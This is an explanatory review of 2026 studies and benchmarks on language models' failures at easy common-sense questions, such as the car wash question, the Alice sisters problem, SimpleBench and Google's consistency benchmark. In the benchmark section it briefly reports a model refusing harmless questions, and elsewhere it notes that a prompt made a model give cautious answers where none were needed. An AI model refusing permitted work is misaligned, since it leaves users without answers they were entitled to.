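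*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) took this much further with 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described. Each includes about six numbers, which make it look like a calculation problem. In one, workers have to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips they need and what the trips will cost. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, recognized the problem and declined to do the calculation in 54.8% and 45.5% of cases, respectively.

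These rates do not indicate how often the models fail on ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the tasks until strong models failed them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models they used for this. Their scoring was also strict. They counted an answer as a failure if it pointed out the problem but did the calculation anyway, as 21.7% of GPT-5.5's answers did.

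### Prompts that seemed to fix the error

Jo tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. Without any instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt added facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 30% of attempts. When the prompt told the model to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, it recommended driving in 85%.

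In all 17 successes, the model had described the task mainly in terms of the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described it in terms of the person. Writing down the goal helped more than having extra facts, because the rest of the answer then followed from a sentence about the car.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an app that coaches people for job interviews. The success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

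Jo blames instructions in the long prompt that encouraged the model to put its conclusion first. This is plausible, since a language model writes its answer in order and cannot revise the opening words. But the long prompt also included an instruction to answer as a candidate in a job interview, and it differed from the short one in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

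Jo's experiments also used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so they cannot show whether a prompt makes a model check the precondition or simply favor driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues used their pairs to test three similar prompts on four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged where a precondition applied, but made it give the cautious answer five points more often where none applied.

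### Counting Alice's sisters

The distance in the car wash question at least gives a reason to walk. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in their "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which should have made no difference. The problem gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The problem doesn't state this, but anyone who pictures the family can see it.

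The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none larger than seven, and ran each one 60 times on GPT-4 with each type of prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. GPT-4o, which scored highest in the main comparison, averaged 59% correct across the four versions.

Models that had failed the original problem did well on control questions about the same family, including how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. They could therefore count Alice as a girl and add one, but went wrong when they had to count her as her brother's sister.

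Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the problem became public, solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on a new one about both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the original problem. They reproduced the pattern by training a small Llama model on that problem. Newer models' success on the viral car wash question could have a similar cause.

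The paper appeared in January 2026, but most of the models it tested are from 2023 to early 2025. Models that reason before answering did better on other versions of the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%, and their scores varied little, while DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied greatly with the numbers used. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few variations, and they do not explain why some numbers are harder than others.

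### Everyday inferences by GPT models and people

Nezhurina and colleagues describe their problem as easy for adults and "arguably even children". *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, tested 147 people and four OpenAI models on a different set of everyday inferences. Participants and models read short stories about objects and people, each with a question and four possible answers. In one story, someone either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it, and the reader has to predict what happens to it. The two versions share almost all their words, so a model that only associates glass with breaking will get one of them wrong.

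The researchers estimate that people correctly answered about 86% of the control versions, such as the one with the gentle landing, and did about as well when they had to infer the damage. GPT-4o was only about three points behind them overall. GPT-4o mini was nine points behind on the control versions and 21 points behind on the versions that required an inference. All four models fell furthest behind on questions about what objects are for and what people intend, and did comparatively well on questions about feelings.

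Some stories required two inferences, such as whether the ornament broke and whether its owner was upset. People got an estimated 52% of these right and GPT-4o 55%, compared with 25% from guessing. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people missed small details in the text, such as whether a character was watching or looking away. In both this study and the car wash survey, people did worse on common-sense questions than might be expected.

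INTUIT and the Alice problem both use control questions to check whether a model has the basic knowledge that the main question needs. The control results were clear for Alice but not for INTUIT, where GPT-4o got only 59% of the knowledge questions right (for instance, which objects in the story were fragile) but did nearly as well as people on the stories that depended on that knowledge. Prunty and colleagues take this combination as a sign of a possible problem with the test. The knowledge questions also offered "There is not enough information to know" as an answer, and a model that leans toward cautious answers may have picked it.

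### Do people leave such facts out of writing?

One explanation for failures of common sense is reporting bias, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. People rarely write down what everyone knows and write a great deal about what is unusual, so their writing gives a distorted picture of the world. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Shwartz and Choi for the point that language models inherit this bias from their training text. Few people have had a reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but advice to walk short distances is common.

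People also leave familiar facts out of the questions they ask. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice for people in difficult circumstances, gives the example of a refugee without papers who asks how to feed a family. The refugee may not mention their legal status, which rules out the usual answer, because it is part of their everyday life.

Larger models seem to overcome some of the bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that larger models did no better on tests of the typical color, shape and material of objects. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on typical colors and concluded that they can overcome certain types of the bias.

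If reporting bias had kept the fact about car washes out of a model altogether, the model should also fail when someone asks about it directly. Jo tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by following each wrong answer with the question, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. Jo admits that the question is leading, since it points to the flaw in the answer.

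Wu and colleagues removed the numbers and the story from their impossible tasks and asked four models about the bare fact. The models were right 90–97% of the time. But the researchers asked only about tasks where the model had already noticed the problem and carried on anyway, so the result does not show what a model knows when it fails to notice the problem.

Some wrong answers in the original setting are more convincing evidence that the model had the relevant fact and did not act on it, because nobody had given it a hint. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then chose "walk". Jo estimates that about a tenth of the failures mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

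Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open models represent the precondition internally. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations just before it answered whether the precondition applied, in 94.5% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing these activations with those from a prompt that stated the precondition moved Qwen3-14B strongly toward the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

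The classifier may have detected differences in wording rather than the precondition, because the scenarios came from the earlier set of prompts, in which the versions with and without a precondition differed in length by ten words on average. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than an answer from the model that explicitly includes the fact.

Some models stated that the car has to be at the car wash and still made the error, so reporting bias does not explain their error through a missing fact. It could still explain why the fact has so little influence on their answers. If people seldom mention the car when they discuss whether to walk or drive, a model may learn a strong link between short distances and walking and only a weak one between washing a car and taking it along. The distance experiment fits this account, since the precondition lowered the preference for walking without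 eliminating it. A direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often people mention such preconditions, then ask both about the car wash.

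## Easy questions put to the models of late 2026

Measuring how often a model gets easy questions wrong requires a large set of questions that people can answer, not just a few viral failures such as the one about the car wash. Researchers have been building such sets for years.

### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing programs with pairs of sentences like these:

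- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The program has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, because a thing fits only into a larger container. The two sentences differ by one word, so a program that always links "it" to the trophy gets the second one wrong. Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the 1970s.

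*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2019 several programs built on pretrained language models had scored above 90% on the challenge, after further training on problems of the same type. These results showed that a model can learn much of what readers use to interpret pronouns without anyone writing the facts down for it.

It did not show that a model would supply a relevant fact unprompted. A schema names both candidates, so a program only has to judge which makes the more plausible sentence. The car wash question leaves out where the car is, and much stronger models still got it wrong seven years later.

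### SimpleBench

A newer test, SimpleBench, covers space and time, social situations and trick wording. It has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, according to *SimpleBench*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and always choose "the most realistic answer". This is a useful hint for trick questions, but people who ask a chat assistant for advice don't usually include it.

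The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from the maker of a web browser. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. With so few answers, chance alone could move the figure by about five points in either direction, and nine other people might have been better or worse at such puzzles.

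SimpleBench initially reported that people outperformed all 13 models it tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro led the models with 76.4% in November 2025, and in June 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko listed Claude Fable as the new leader with 81.9%. By November 2026 the SimpleBench site had crossed out its claim that people beat every model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

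The highest score Tabbit found on the leaderboard on September 8, 2026, was 86.6%, for Claude Fable 5.1, followed by 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Developers have released newer models since, so the record may now be higher. A three-point lead over nine people is too small to show that models are better than people at these questions, but people no longer have the large advantage they had in 2024.

An average over five attempts also hides whether a model fails the same questions every time or different ones on each attempt.

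### How Google's researchers chose their questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, measures the two kinds of failure separately. Kelly and colleagues at Google first collected social media posts showing simple mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions of the same types. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

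A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a wrong answer by a leading model had to look absurd. For each question, the researchers wrote variants with the same logic, for instance by renaming the people or rearranging the picture. At least one model also had to get each variant wrong.

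This produced 315 families of related questions. Four people then tried the original question in each family, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four solved it. They dropped another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, incorrect reference answers and variants that changed the task. That was almost half of the remaining families, even though the researchers had designed every question to be simple.

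The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The researchers selected questions that a model had answered incorrectly, so the error rates do not apply to everyday requests. But the researchers were not targeting the newest models, since 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the questions were written.

### Single tries and repeated tries

Each model answered every question six times. Its single-try accuracy is the share of all its answers that were right. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, then

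consistency on one question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six right answers give a consistency of 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0.

Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives its family consistency, the chance of getting all 16 tries right. One wrong answer can lower it sharply. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family consistency of only 33%.

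The table shows both measures for seven of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning setting. The last two columns give family consistency for the 18 reasoning and language families and the 51 vision families.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | Reasoning and language, all 16 | Vision, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
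| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 52.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 4.1% |

The top five models got 96–98% of single tries right, but their family consistency averaged only 85.8%. Small differences in accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right. Some of that gap came from Claude refusing to answer harmless questions. Counting its refusals as correct would raise its family consistency from 63.0% to 67.4%.

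Much of the drop is simple multiplication. GPT-6.2 Astra's average consistency on one question was 97.5%. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family consistency would be

0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. The actual figure of 92.4% is slightly higher because a model that fails one question in a family is somewhat more likely to fail another.

Repeated tries at the same question are much less independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's tries were independent, each with a 97.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does better because it nearly always gets a question right on every try or wrong on every try. It had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries and a 97.5% chance of four right answers, so trying again would seldom correct a mistake. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, those chances were 83.6% and 52.6%,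 so four tries at the same question would produce both right and wrong answers 31% of the time.

### Did the models lack the ability?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. They point out that the best models had a 99.3–100% chance of getting at least one of the 16 tries in a family right.

However, one success in 16 is an easy standard to meet, and guessing would often be enough on questions with only a few plausible answers. With its reasoning set to low, an older model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, met the standard in 92.2% of families but had a family consistency of 0.0%.

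The pattern of errors within families is better evidence for their conclusion. Among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions. The model had answered the other three correctly on all six tries, which it could hardly have done by luck on most of these tasks, so it could do the task but got one version wrong.

Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The 18 models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant and 11 on the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked the variant for ambiguity, but the volunteers answered only the original question in each family, so people might find this variant harder too.

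### What the test measures about language

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed, and had little to do with understanding text. The nine best models had a family consistency of 83–97% on the 57 text-only families and 64–89% on the 79 families with images.

Many of the text-only questions involve following a procedure, such as sorting a list, reversing a string of letters or obeying an instruction about format. Only four families test common-sense and physical reasoning, which here means basic physics, gravity and knowing that objects still exist when nobody can see them. Another three test implied meaning, including sarcasm and the practical point of a remark. No category covers word definitions or links between words, so an inference like the one from "newsagent" to "newspaper vendor"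 has no place in the test.

Seven families are too few to measure how reliably a model makes common-sense inferences from text. A model that failed half of all possible common-sense families would still pass four chosen at random about 6% of the time. The broader group for reasoning and language is also small, with 18 families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on it, equivalent to failing two families, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. The test therefore cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse at language than at vision.

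In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. These errors are closer to the failures in entailment tests. The model answered the familiar version of the puzzle even though the question included the changed detail, which resembles the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found in 2023.

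These percentages are approximate because a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors by cause. It read one wrong answer per question from each tested model, and the researchers assumed that the tested model's other wrong answers to that question had the same cause. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

The researchers counted 132 question-model pairs in which the model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, most of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these pairs, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain those errors.

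### What more reasoning changes

Many current models let the user set how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues compared several settings and gave the models no search engine or other tools. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Measure | No reasoning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 55.0% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| All 16 tries | 8.0% | 36.6% | 44.7% |
| Reasoning and language, all 16 | 5.9% | 28.8% | 48.5% |
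| Vision, all 16 | 14.9% | 30.5% | 29.2% |

The low setting provided 78% of the gain in family consistency. Even without reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a 93.7% chance of getting at least one of the 16 tries in a family right. Reasoning therefore mostly helped it succeed more often at tasks it could already do some of the time.

Since the model had no outside source of facts, the improvement came from abilities and knowledge it already had. This agrees with the study by Calderon and colleagues, in which models that reasoned first recovered many facts they could not recall directly. Reasoning can help with more than recall. For example, a model needs to keep track of its place to reverse a long string of letters, and writing out the steps lets it do so.

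Most of the largest gains were in tasks of this second type. Averaged over the 18 models, moving from the low to the highest reasoning setting raised family consistency by 26 points for editing and reordering text and by 28.5 points for following constraints. The gain was 13.8 points for common-sense and physical reasoning and 10.7 points for implied meaning. These two smaller gains come from only four and three families, respectively, so they are weak evidence that reasoning helps a model supply a fact the text leaves unsaid.

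Reasoning helped least with perception. Object counting improved by only 1.9 points, presumably because a model that has missed an object in the picture cannot find it by reasoning. On Gemini 4 Carbon, the higher setting raised family consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

The effect also depended on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18.1 points overall at the higher setting, but its score for reasoning and language stayed at 88.9%. Gemini 4 Neon scored one point lower overall at the higher setting, which could be due to chance. Users therefore can't assume that the highest setting will give them reliable common-sense answers.

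### How people did

The human volunteers worked with pen and paper, without calculators, search engines or AI. They got 80.3% of their answers right on the original questions from all 315 families, and 90.8% on the original questions from the 136 families kept in the final test. The second figure is higher partly because the researchers had removed the questions that people most often got wrong.

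On single tries, 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8%. The comparison with unaided people is not exact, because the models also answered the variants, but they did about equally well on the originals and the variants. The best models of late 2026 therefore make fewer mistakes than an unaided person on questions that Kelly and colleagues chose because models had got them wrong.

Nobody measured whether people would get all 16 tries right. If people succeeded 90.8% of the time and each try were independent, they would get all 16 right in about 21% of families. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who has understood a question will usually answer it correctly again. But the calculation shows why a model's family consistency should not be compared with the human score for single answers.

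People and models also had difficulty with different kinds of questions. On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and procedural tasks, at 76%. On the final questions, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and procedural tasks. Models almost always answered logical deduction questions correctly, though these were the hardest type for people.

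A person's sense of which common-sense questions are easy is a poor guide to which ones a model will get wrong. Models did no better on the questions that all four volunteers had solved than on those that only three had solved. People also make some of the same mistakes as models. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four volunteers accepted the false assumption and named a real treaty.
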